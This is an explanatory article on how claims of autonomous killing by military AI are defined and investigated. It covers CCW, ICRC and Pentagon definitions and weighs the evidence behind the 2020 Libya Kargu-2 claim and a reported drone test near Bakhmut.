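# Reporting and investigating military AI incidents: what happens to claims of autonomous killing

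## What counts as an autonomous killing and what must be shown to confirm one

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target by itself once a person has activated it. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship and has been in service since 1980. Published accounts conflict on when an autonomous weapon first killed someone.

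At least three events have been reported as the first autonomous killing. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in March 2021 about drones used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020. A second claim concerns a weapon test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia after its software chose what to hit, according to a New York Times investigation that the Hindustan Times summarised in *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

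Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Times that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. There could still be earlier cases that nobody documented, or in which the dead were soldiers or the drone was not Russian. The day after the Times published, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, still said that fully autonomous weapons were not known to be in use against human targets. Both statements can be true, because the Zaporizhzhia drone was most likely aiming at propane tanks rather than people. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* that an anti-personnel mine is in a sense an autonomous weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Under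 a definition that broad, the first autonomous killing happened before digital computers existed, long before any of the cases now proposed as the first.

### One truck, three ways of choosing it

An army might have small explosive drones, each with an onboard camera and computer, and want to use them to destroy fuel trucks behind enemy lines.

A target-proposing system suggests or ranks targets for a human to approve. For example, software at headquarters might search reconnaissance pictures, mark one truck as a probable military tanker and put it on a ranked list. An officer then looks at the picture and approves the strike, and a pilot flies a drone into the truck. +972 Magazine and the Guardian have described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, as proposing targets in this way. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing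 intelligence sources.

Now suppose a pilot spots the same truck on the drone's video feed and marks it on the screen. Jamming cuts the radio link a few hundred metres from the truck, but software keeps tracking it and steers the drone through the final seconds. Soldiers call it last-mile autonomy when a human picks the target and software finishes the flight. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use it routinely.

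Or suppose the crew load a profile of a fuel truck, draw a search area on a map and launch. Nobody has seen this particular truck. The drone's software finds something that matches the profile and dives on it, and the crew learn what they hit afterwards, if at all. Here the drone is working as an autonomous weapon. A witness by the road would have seen the same thing each time, a drone flying into a truck.

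Real cases are harder to classify. An officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds apiece has formally picked each one, and de Roucy-Rochegonde asks what supervision would keep such approval from becoming a rubber stamp. Official wording can also be ambiguous. The Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine's defence ministry held tests in September 2026 in which a drone had to find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on to it from at least 500 metres away and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said a human makes the decision to use the technology. That would be true of all three attacks on the fuel truck, so it doesn't establish whether a human picked the vehicle.

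### What states agreed in paragraph 25

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons. Anews reported after the treaty's review conference in November 2026 that the group's mandate now runs through 2028.

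On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25. Sari quotes the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers weapons and technological components that operate together, where the combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, without intervention by its human operator.

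Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record how the group understood this sentence. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. The same reading applies to the word "lethal", so a system that can kill falls within the characterisation even when its user only destroys an empty vehicle with it.

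The chair's second clarification matters more for anyone investigating a death. People always decide something before an autonomous weapon flies, if only what sort of thing it should look for, so the states needed a rule for how much human choice takes a weapon outside the characterisation. In den Bosch distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". If the crew in the example order the drone to find fuel trucks in a given area, they have set a category and the software determines which truck to hit, so the weapon stays within the characterisation. If they have themselves identified a particular convoy and send the drone against it, they have determined a specific group, and the exclusion in the second sentence of subparagraph 25(a) applies.

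Several delegations had wanted a tighter exclusion. In the debate of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh asked for "group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have determined each target in the group. Panama and Colombia also preferred that word order. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because the operator's assessment of the target becomes more outdated the longer and farther a weapon travels. The chair's clarification partly addresses Bangladesh's concern, since a mere category no longer counts as a specific group, but it still allows software to choose among the vehicles in a formation that people have picked. It doesn't address Ireland's concern, because it covers who determined the group but not how long ago they did so.

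### The Red Cross and Pentagon definitions

The two other definitions in common use differ on this point. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers mines and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Software that only navigates, or that locks on to a target already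 defined, does not make a weapon autonomous, and the ICRC deals with decision-support tools separately.

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 text counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can pick out and attack targets with no more input from an operator. But the directive also has a class of semi-autonomous weapons, which Sari quotes it as describing as "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

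The think tank CNAS (2021) describes a twentieth-century version of the American ATACMS missile that was to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of armoured vehicles chosen by a human. Each submunition would then search for a vehicle and attack it. Under the directive, that looks like a semi-autonomous weapon, and the chair's example of a formation that personnel have identified suggests the same answer under paragraph 25. The ICRC would probably call it autonomous, since it lists sensor-fused munitions, which work on a similar principle, among the weapons that fit its definition. So even if everyone agreed on the facts of an attack, a soldier killed by such a submunition could be counted as the victim of an autonomous weapon under one definition but not another.

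The definitions give the same answers for the fuel truck. Most of the disputed claims concern single small drones, and for these claims the harder problem is finding out which of the three arrangements the crew used.

### Why capability does not settle a particular attack

States mainly want a capability test for legal review, and it suits that purpose because lawyers who review a weapon before an army buys it need to know what it could do in any of its settings. An investigator needs to know the mode of engagement, meaning whether a person, software or both chose the target in a particular attack. Evidence that a drone's software could not have selected a target disproves a claim of autonomous killing, but evidence that it could have done so shows only that the claim is possible.

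A photograph of a weapon's wreckage or the maker's brochure cannot show which mode a crew used, because many weapons can work in more than one. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's essay for the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a target-recognition mode that compares what its seeker detects with target types it learned before the strike. The user sets rules for whether it may turn to a secondary target. Small drones can be even harder to tell apart. One with last-mile autonomy and one that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer; the difference is in the software and in whether a person made the final choice. Software can also change during a flight, as when the US Air Force's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, switched from one company's autonomy software to another's.

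An autonomous killing is also harder to confirm when weapons are networked. Paragraph 25 covers components "operating together", and Sari observes that in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that identifies a target may change from one engagement to the next. A drone recovered from the rubble may therefore not have held the software that selected the target.

"Software chose the target" also needs a more exact meaning than it usually gets, because nobody leaves the whole choice to a machine. People decide, for example, that enemy fuel trucks are worth attacking, assemble the images from which the software learns to recognise one, and set how close a match must be. In Sari's analysis, they hand over individuation, the decision that a particular object is the one to strike. Whether software chose the target therefore depends on whether a person had already settled on the particular object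 or group when the weapon last needed human input.

Even good evidence can leave room for dispute about whether people or software chose the target. The Zaporizhzhia operators launched their drones towards a petrol station, and the software then apparently aimed for propane tanks. If the crew had designated the station as the target, one could argue that the software chose only where to hit it. If they sent the drones to the area to hit whatever matched the software's target criteria, the software chose the target. The Hindustan Times interprets the evidence as showing that the software chose.

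### What a claim has to establish

A report of an autonomous killing contains four claims: the attack took place, people were killed, this weapon killed them, and software chose the target. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and each requires different evidence.

The easiest point to establish is usually that an attack took place. Relevant evidence includes video that analysts can match to a location, satellite images from before and after, damage on the ground, emergency service records and statements from either army.

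Confirming a death requires the victim's name, or at least a body, hospital or burial records, or relatives who can attest to the loss. Reports of autonomous attacks sometimes skip this step because it is easy to assume that a weapon that hit its target also killed someone. Death counts also change. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead in Zaporizhzhia, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), and the toll later rose to three.

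To link the deaths to the weapon, an investigator looks for fragments with serial numbers, blast damage that fits the warhead, wounds that fit the blast, and evidence that rules out other weapons fired at the time. This may be feasible in a city struck by a few drones, but it often isn't on a battlefield under artillery fire, particularly if the side that holds the ground is unwilling to let investigators in.

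The choice of target leaves almost no trace outside the weapon. The best evidence is the operational log, which records the weapon's sensor data, target selection and actions, but in most attacks the log burns with the drone or stays with the army that launched it. Without the log, software and target images on a recovered computer can show what the drone was set up to look for, and the crew's orders and testimony can show what they intended. Radio evidence is weaker than it seems, because a drone with no antenna had no pilot in its last seconds but may have been flying to coordinates that a human entered before launch, in which case a human chose the target.

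The standard of proof is how sure an investigator must be before stating a finding, and it applies to the whole chain. An investigator who is 95% sure of the attack, 95% sure of the deaths given the attack, and 95% sure of the weapon given the deaths, but only 50% sure that software chose the target, should be about 43% sure of the complete claim. A report can therefore have real footage and identified victims while its claim of an autonomous killing is still more likely wrong than right.

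### Incidents, accidents, violations and lawful killings

Proof that an autonomous weapon killed someone does not show that anything went wrong. If the driver of the fuel truck was an enemy soldier who was neither wounded nor surrendering, the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), generally allows an army to kill him, and no treaty yet makes an exception for autonomous weapons as such. The ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans. It considers their use against people difficult or impossible to reconcile with IHL, because a person can surrender or be wounded between launch and strike.

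An incident is an event in which a military AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm that was unintended, unlawful or unexplained. It need not involve an autonomous weapon. An incident can occur, for instance, when a system that proposes targets lists the wrong house and an officer approves it. If the drone in the example hits a village water tanker because the tanker resembles a fuel truck, that is an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. It is also an accident, because nobody wanted the result.

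It may also be a violation of IHL. IHL requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off an attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. A crew that took every feasible precaution and still hit the tanker may have broken no rule, but one that launched near the village knowing the software confused the two kinds of truck probably did. A crew can also violate IHL when the weapon works perfectly, if they set it to look for civilians.

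Lawyers disagree about where to look for the breach. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the people who launch it must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found one, so the duty to verify continues after launch, with the machine doing part of the checking. An investigator who follows the ICRC will concentrate on what the commander knew at launch. One who follows Sari will also need the log, to establish what the software matched and the confidence of the match.

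A claim is examined when someone with access to evidence has tested it and published a finding, even if the finding is that the claim was false or that nobody could tell whether it was true. A claim is absorbed when people repeat it as fact without such a test. No one has published an investigation of the Libya or Bakhmut claims. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists could read what the drone had been trained to attack because whoever built it had left its computer unencrypted.

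## Two claims with no published investigation: Libya in 2020 and the test near Bakhmut

Nobody has published the contents of a drone's computer from Libya or from the test near Bakhmut. The Libya claim rests on one paragraph of a United Nations sanctions report, and the Bakhmut claim on what a Ukrainian drone manufacturer told journalists in June 2026 about a test roughly two years earlier.

### The sanctions panel in Libya

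In April 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government weapons and military advisers, and the United Arab Emirates supplied Haftar with air-defence missiles. A UN arms embargo prohibited these transfers.

The Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2011 to monitor the arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban (Global Sanctions, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*, 2026). The claim about autonomous weapons comes from the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document covering October 2019 to January 2021. To monitor the embargo, the six experts who signed the report had to establish who had shipped what to whom. How a weapon chose its targets made no difference to that work, because a Turkish drone in Tripoli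 broke the embargo whether or not anyone was flying it.

The drone is the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter used as a loitering munition. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes it with both a manual and an autonomous mode.

### What paragraph 63 claims

On 27 March 2020 the government's prime minister announced an offensive, and by early June government forces had pushed Haftar's away from Tripoli. In paragraph 63 the panel wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons systems "such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

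The word "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting. Turkey had also supplied Bayraktar TB-2s, much larger drones that a crew flies by remote control, and the statement about hunting would be true even if TB-2s had made all of these attacks. The panel's statement about programming is a stronger claim, because it implies that some autonomous weapons were present and that somebody had set them up.

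It is less clear which weapons those were, since "such as" makes the Kargu-2 only an example. The panel's table of embargo violations lists another loitering munition on the government's side, the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s. According to an article by James Vincent for The Verge, reprinted in Petra Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, searching for air-defence radar, and drops onto any radar it finds. If the panel was thinking partly of Harpys, its sentence about programming may well be true but describes nothing new. The panel's terms don't settle the question, because it calls the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system in paragraph 63 and a loitering munition in the table.

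"Remotely engaged" normally describes an attack that a person directs from a distance. Perhaps the experts chose the verb to suit the piloted drones and used it for the others too. Even so, the wording does not help show that no human picked the targets.

The sentence about programming is the best evidence of autonomy in the report, but it may mean either that crews in Libya switched their drones to autonomous mode for these attacks or only that the drones had such a mode. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) describes the product's autonomous mode in nearly the same words that the panel used for the weapons in Libya, which makes the second reading plausible. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one. Last-mile autonomy would fit part of the wording, because a drone that has already locked on to a truck needs no link to reach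 it. It would not fit the word "find", which implies that the weapon searches for targets itself.

Paragraph 63 reports no deaths. Readers have sometimes inferred them from the next paragraph, where the panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons together had been highly effective against Haftar's Pantsir S-1 systems and that "these suffered significant casualties". Vincent took "these" to mean Haftar's forces, but grammatically it refers to the Pantsirs, which are truck-mounted air-defence systems. Soldiers operate them, so some probably died, but the panel did not say so, and it did not separate the effects of the piloted drones from those of the autonomous weapons.

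The panel also gave no date or place for the attack. Press accounts usually put it in March 2020, but the panel wrote only that the hunting followed the announcement of 27 March. It dated its identification of the Kargu-2 in Libya to 27 May. According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, the experts noted that the drone might have been operational since January. There may have been no single attack that could be dated. Paragraph 63 reads like a summary of several weeks of fighting, and it appears in a part of the report about how Turkish weapons turned the war.

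### The evidence behind the paragraph

Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. The panel did include such a footnote, but attached it to the next sentence, which is about the jamming of Haftar's drones. A separate footnote covers the whole discussion of how the war had changed. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader can't tell which of these supports the sentence about programming, which could have come from an officer who watched a crew prepare the drones or from an analyst who had read STM's brochure.

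The panel referred readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic, for evidence on the Kargu-2 itself. It used such infographics to present the details and evidence of major arms transfers, and it cited annex 30 beside the Kargu-2 in its table of Turkish violations. Photographs of remnants are good evidence of a transfer. They can show that the model reached Libya, and perhaps where someone found the remnants, but not how a crew used the weapon.

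Elsewhere in the same report, the panel published detailed evidence about a particular attack. On 4 January 2020 a missile hit the Military Academy in Tripoli. The panel reproduced a health ministry statement listing 30 dead and 33 wounded, and a technical report by Libyan military engineers who had inspected the site. The engineers collected fragments and matched them to a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7 missile. They also recorded the thickness of the asphalt and concrete in the academy's square and listed dead and injured students by rank and number. The engineers worked for one side in the war, and their figure of 32 dead does not match the ministry's. But another investigator could check all of these details, and paragraph 63 contains nothing like them.

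When the panel investigated the use of explosive weapons against civilians, it wanted at least three kinds of source, such as two eyewitnesses, imagery of fragments from unrelated sources, or death certificates if fewer than ten people had died. It gave its standard of proof in these cases as "beyond a reasonable doubt", directly after describing the much lower standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Paragraph 63 concerns soldiers and is part of a background discussion, so its claim about programming may not have met either standard.

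The experts also had poor access. The pandemic restricted their travel, and they mention one trip to Libya, in late November 2020, months after the retreat. Haftar's army would have known best whether its soldiers had died and how, but its contact officer never answered the panel's letters.

Outside experts disagreed about what the passage implied. Zachary Kallenborn, who helped bring it to public attention, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that machine-learning systems took part in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously but saw no proof that anyone had. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting. The panel names 155 mm howitzers and rocket launchers among the weapons that supported the breakout from Tripoli, so any of several weapons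 could have killed a soldier on the road out of the city.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), complains of "scant technical detail" and considers two possibilities. The drones may have distinguished many kinds of target, as their maker advertised, or they may only have locked on to something with their cameras and followed it, much as a heat-seeking missile does. People watching from the ground could hardly have known which, or whether the drones had a data link, as Kallenborn also pointed out. A soldier under attack could not have known that the drones needed no link, so whoever gave the panel that detail probably got it from the crews, the software or the sales literature.

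### Turkey's denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button before the Kargu-2 attacks and can cancel at any time before it strikes. According to EurAsian Times (2021), which relayed the interview, he said the drone's autonomy helped it navigate and tell people, animals and vehicles apart, and that "we are not there yet" on anything further. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, differed slightly, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability but that a human always issues the final order. Unnamed Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that their side had used Kargu-2s in Libya several times. They said the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

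All of these people had reasons to deny the claim. But they agree on the most important point, and the military sources admitted something awkward for Turkey, since every Kargu-2 in Libya breached the embargo. This makes their accounts somewhat more believable than a flat denial, and the best evidence that crews attacked with Kargu-2s in Libya.

The denials differ in their details. Demir said that humans also controlled the flight to the target, whereas Güleryüz and the military sources described navigation as autonomous. Güleryüz suggested that the technology was not ready, but Demir said that it was. The trade press blurred the difference between what the drone could do and what it had done. In the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021), STM denies that the drone could attack autonomously, but in the article's first sentence it denies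 that anyone had used it that way. STM's website, which Vincent quotes, advertised learning algorithms that respond to targets such as vehicles and persons, but in the company's promotional videos an operator selects the target and the drone only performs the dive. If crews in Libya worked that way, these were cases of last-mile autonomy. A recording from one control station would have supported STM's version far better than an interview, but none of the three denials came with one.

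The United Nations declined to comment when journalists asked in 2021, saying that the report had gone to a sanctions committee for review, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. The committee had already considered the report on 5 March, before most of the press noticed paragraph 63. The panel has continued its work on the embargo, submitting another final report to the committee in May 2022, according to its *Letter dated 24 May 2022 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2022). In May 2026 it again found Turkey in breach, along with Belarus, Egypt, Italy and Pakistan. Findings of a breach concern deliveries. The panel depends on governments to answer its letters, so it would have had trouble getting a drone's log from one. Neither the committee nor Turkey has published a test of the claim about programming.

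### Kokhanovskyy's account

The source for the Bakhmut claim is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described how the weapons worked. He told New Scientist about the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The story became public on 10 June 2026.

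The test involved ten quadcopters. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that the drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to the website AI Directory, the team concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers.

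If the description is accurate, this was an autonomous weapon under any common definition, because the crew set an area and let the software find whatever was there. The lack of a link between the drone and its crew makes the case for autonomy strong, but it also explains why no one has a recording of the attack. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University makes this point in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), where he expects such weapons to leave few operator logs or video feeds.

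Kokhanovskyy has an interest in this claim being believed. He sells drones, and a story in which ten drones flew off and killed the enemy unaided is good advertising. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he also wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step. But he was describing something his government says its forces don't do, and he volunteered that nobody had watched it happen. If he had invented the story, he would probably have claimed to have a video, or at least reported more deaths.

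If each of the ten drones carried one charge, two dead soldiers and a truck account for at most three of them, and fewer if the soldiers died in or beside the truck. The others may have crashed, missed, attacked the same target twice, or hit something that the piloted drones did not find. Any strikes on tree stumps or old wrecks would show what the software classified as a target. It is also unclear from the account whether the software was designed to detect people. dev.ua recalls reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help, though not infantry. The software may have selected only the truck, and the soldiers may have died because they were next to it.

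Outlets differ on who did the testing. dev.ua attributes it to the Ukrainian military, while Russ Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, writes that the company sent the piloted drones to look for results. An investigator would want to settle this first, because it determines who holds the mission files and whose officer approved the launch.

### What Ukrainian officials and commanders said

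Niles reports that Ukrainian military officials did not respond to New Scientist's questions about the test. At the press event, officials said that AI helps identify targets and plan attacks but that humans make the final decision. Mako writes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will.

A Ukrainian commander also said that his forces use only semi-autonomous systems under human oversight and follow international humanitarian law, according to Pulse Augur's *Ukraine claims autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in test*, a machine-written summary of an Ars Technica article. His statement is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's account, since he could truthfully describe his own forces in 2026 without knowing what another unit tried once two years earlier.

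Ukraine's rules are a better argument against the claim, but not a decisive one. According to dev.ua, which cites New Scientist's sources in the defence industry, the government currently prohibits AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. Mako's version of the ban isn't limited to personnel, so it would also outlaw the last-mile autonomy that Ukrainian crews use every day against vehicles, and dev.ua's narrower version makes more sense. But dev.ua describes the rules in 2026, and nobody has said when they took effect or whether they allowed exceptions for tests. Kokhanovskyy himself says the restrictions are why the project went no further. Tom's Hardware adds that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rules.

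The state of the technology gives some reason for doubt. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both Russia and Ukraine struggled to bring machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025, and put their effort instead into fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that carries the pilot's signal despite jamming. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle and then swerve away at the last minute. Ten quadcopters that killed everything in an area would have been well ahead of this technology, but a hit or two would have been consistent with it. A single test that nobody repeated is also about what one would expect from equipment that worked only occasionally.

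### The date and the place

Most outlets date the test to 2024 and place it near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in the Donetsk region about ten kilometres apart. Mako specifies mid-2024 and Chasiv Yar. But SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test about two years earlier "during a Ukrainian counteroffensive", and these details are hard to reconcile.

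Russia captured Bakhmut in May 2023. Ukraine's counteroffensive began the next month, included attacks on both flanks of the town, and was over by the end of that year. In the spring and summer of 2024, Russian forces were attacking westwards from Bakhmut into Chasiv Yar. A test during the counteroffensive would therefore have happened in 2023, about three years before Kokhanovskyy spoke. A test in mid-2024 could have taken place during a counteroffensive only if the word refers to a small local counterattack.

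None of this shows that he made the story up. People misdate things, and a journalist may have added the counteroffensive to explain where Bakhmut was. But an investigator needs to know which summer to request satellite pictures, unit diaries or Russian casualty records for. The date also affects how likely the story is, because a search-and-attack quadcopter would have been even more remarkable in the summer of 2023. The 2023 reports of unaided attacks on vehicles do suggest, though, that somebody was trying.

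### From bodies to cause

Kokhanovskyy's team sent drones into an area, found bodies there afterwards and concluded that the drones had killed these people. The strength of this inference depends mostly on how likely it was that bodies would have been there anyway, which the team did not report.

Suppose that before anyone looked, the chance that the drones had killed someone was even. Suppose also that if they had, the piloted drones would have found bodies nine times out of ten; they might miss a man under trees. All the figures here are illustrations and nobody has measured them. Write *K* for "the autonomous drones killed someone" and *B* for "the piloted drones found bodies". Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the drones killed, once the bodies have turned up:

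P(*K* given *B*) = 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *b*)

Here *b* is the background chance, the chance that the team would find bodies even if the drones had killed nobody. In a hundred such tests, the drones would kill people in fifty, and the team would find bodies in forty-five of those. In the other fifty the drones would kill nobody, and how often the team still found bodies would depend on *b*.

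| Background chance of bodies | Tests with bodies, drones killed | Tests with bodies, drones did not kill | Belief that the drones killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 45 | 1 | about 98% |

If the background chance is 0.6, the bodies hardly count as evidence, because they raise the estimate only from 50% to 60%. A chance that high is not absurd for an area three to five kilometres from the launch point, which was within range of mortars, artillery and ordinary piloted drones. Soldiers on both sides often had to leave their dead where they fell, and wrecked trucks stay even longer. The background chance would be much lower if the truck was still burning when the piloted drones arrived, or if the bodies still showed up warm on a thermal camera. Nothing Kokhanovskyy is reported to have said settles this, and "later" could mean ten minutes or the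 next morning.

Footage from before and after the attack could lower the figure to about 0.02. A piloted drone would have to film the area shortly before the launch, showing the truck intact and the men alive, and again straight after the attack, with no shelling in between. That is not difficult to arrange for a planned test, so it is disappointing that nobody has mentioned any such footage.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who takes the Institute for the Study of War's findings seriously might give the drones only a 20% chance of killing anyone. With a background chance of 0.3, the bodies would raise that estimate to about 43%, so it would still be more likely that something else killed the soldiers. Before-and-after footage would raise the same sceptic's estimate to about 92%. Good footage would therefore bring together people who started far apart, which the bodies alone would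 barely do.

The calculation also assumes that the test happened and that the team found what Kokhanovskyy says it found. For a reader who is 80% sure of that and otherwise accepts the middle row of the table, the probability that autonomous drones killed these soldiers is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. There may also be a selection effect. If several companies ran similar tests and only one had deaths to report, journalists would have heard a single account like this one.

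Film from before the launch could also create a difficulty. If the launch crew had watched the truck and the two men on a screen before drawing the search area around them, one could argue that people had picked the targets and the software had only found them again. Under the chair's reading of paragraph 25, a vehicle and crew that personnel have already identified could count as a specific group of targets. The most useful recording would therefore come from a drone whose pictures the launch crew did not see until afterwards.

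### The four-part test

On the four points that a claim of autonomous killing has to establish, the two cases are strong and weak in nearly opposite places.

| What the claim must establish | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|
| An attack took place | Supported in general: Turkish military sources confirm that Kargu-2s saw use. No date or place for any one attack | The word of one named participant, with an uncertain date and no official confirmation |
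| People died | Very likely in the campaign as a whole. The panel attributes no death to a Kargu-2 | A sighting of about two bodies from the air. No names and no published footage |
| This weapon killed them | Unsupported. Artillery, rockets and piloted drones were all in action | An inference from bodies found afterwards, of unknown strength |
| Software chose the target | One ambiguous sentence, which STM and Turkish officials contradict | A clear description by the maker, which no one has checked |

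For Libya, there is decent evidence that crews attacked with Kargu-2s, but almost none that the drones operated autonomously or killed anyone. Even a log showing a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode over a retreating convoy would not show that anyone died in that attack. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, noted in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed people without supervision. He thought the argument over the first death was misguided and was more interested in whether the drones could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier.

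The main doubt about the Bakhmut claim is whether the drones killed the men. If they did, and if they flew with no link to their crew into an area whose contents the crew had not seen, then software almost certainly chose what to hit. The Bakhmut claim is therefore the stronger of the two, and a reasonable person could think it more likely true than false. Neither claim has been confirmed, although some later retellings present them as confirmed.

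No one was obliged to investigate either claim, because both concern attacks on enemy soldiers, which are generally lawful. Both claims could still be tested. The Libya panel wrote that when naming a source would have endangered someone, it had placed the evidence in secure UN archives, so any evidence for the sentence about programming may still exist. For the test near Bakhmut, Aero Center or the unit involved would need to produce the piloted drones' video, the mission files and the software version used that day.

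## How an untested claim comes to be repeated as fact

The UN panel's report on Libya came out in March 2021, but paragraph 63 attracted little notice until late May, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an article by Zachary Kallenborn. He wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case involving a weapon based on artificial intelligence. NPR's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) quoted that sentence in full. Other outlets retold the story within days, and many left out the "if".

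### Libya in the headlines

Headlines often presented the claim as fact while the articles beneath them were more cautious. Aviation Week's article began by saying that a Turkish quadcopter "may have attacked retreating forces", but its headline said that Turkish drones "Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode". NPR's headline described a drone with a mind of its own being used in combat, but two paragraphs in, the article noted that the UN report did not explicitly say the weapon had killed anyone.

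Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating as fact that a drone able to pick its own targets "attacked soldiers", and added "If confirmed" in the next sentence. Axios also shortened the panel's phrase to "hunted down and ... engaged", cutting "remotely", the one word that counts against autonomy. This was probably just to save space, but Axios also applied the phrase to the Kargu-2 alone, when the panel had written about piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons.

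Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* cited a UN report for the claim that an autonomous drone "may have killed people for the first time". The claim is hedged, but the panel of experts that wrote the report had not reported any deaths. The Independent gave the claim more authority by attributing it in its first sentence to "a recent report by the UN Security Council", though it named the panel further down. The Council, a body of fifteen governments, had not endorsed the six experts' account of how the drones worked.

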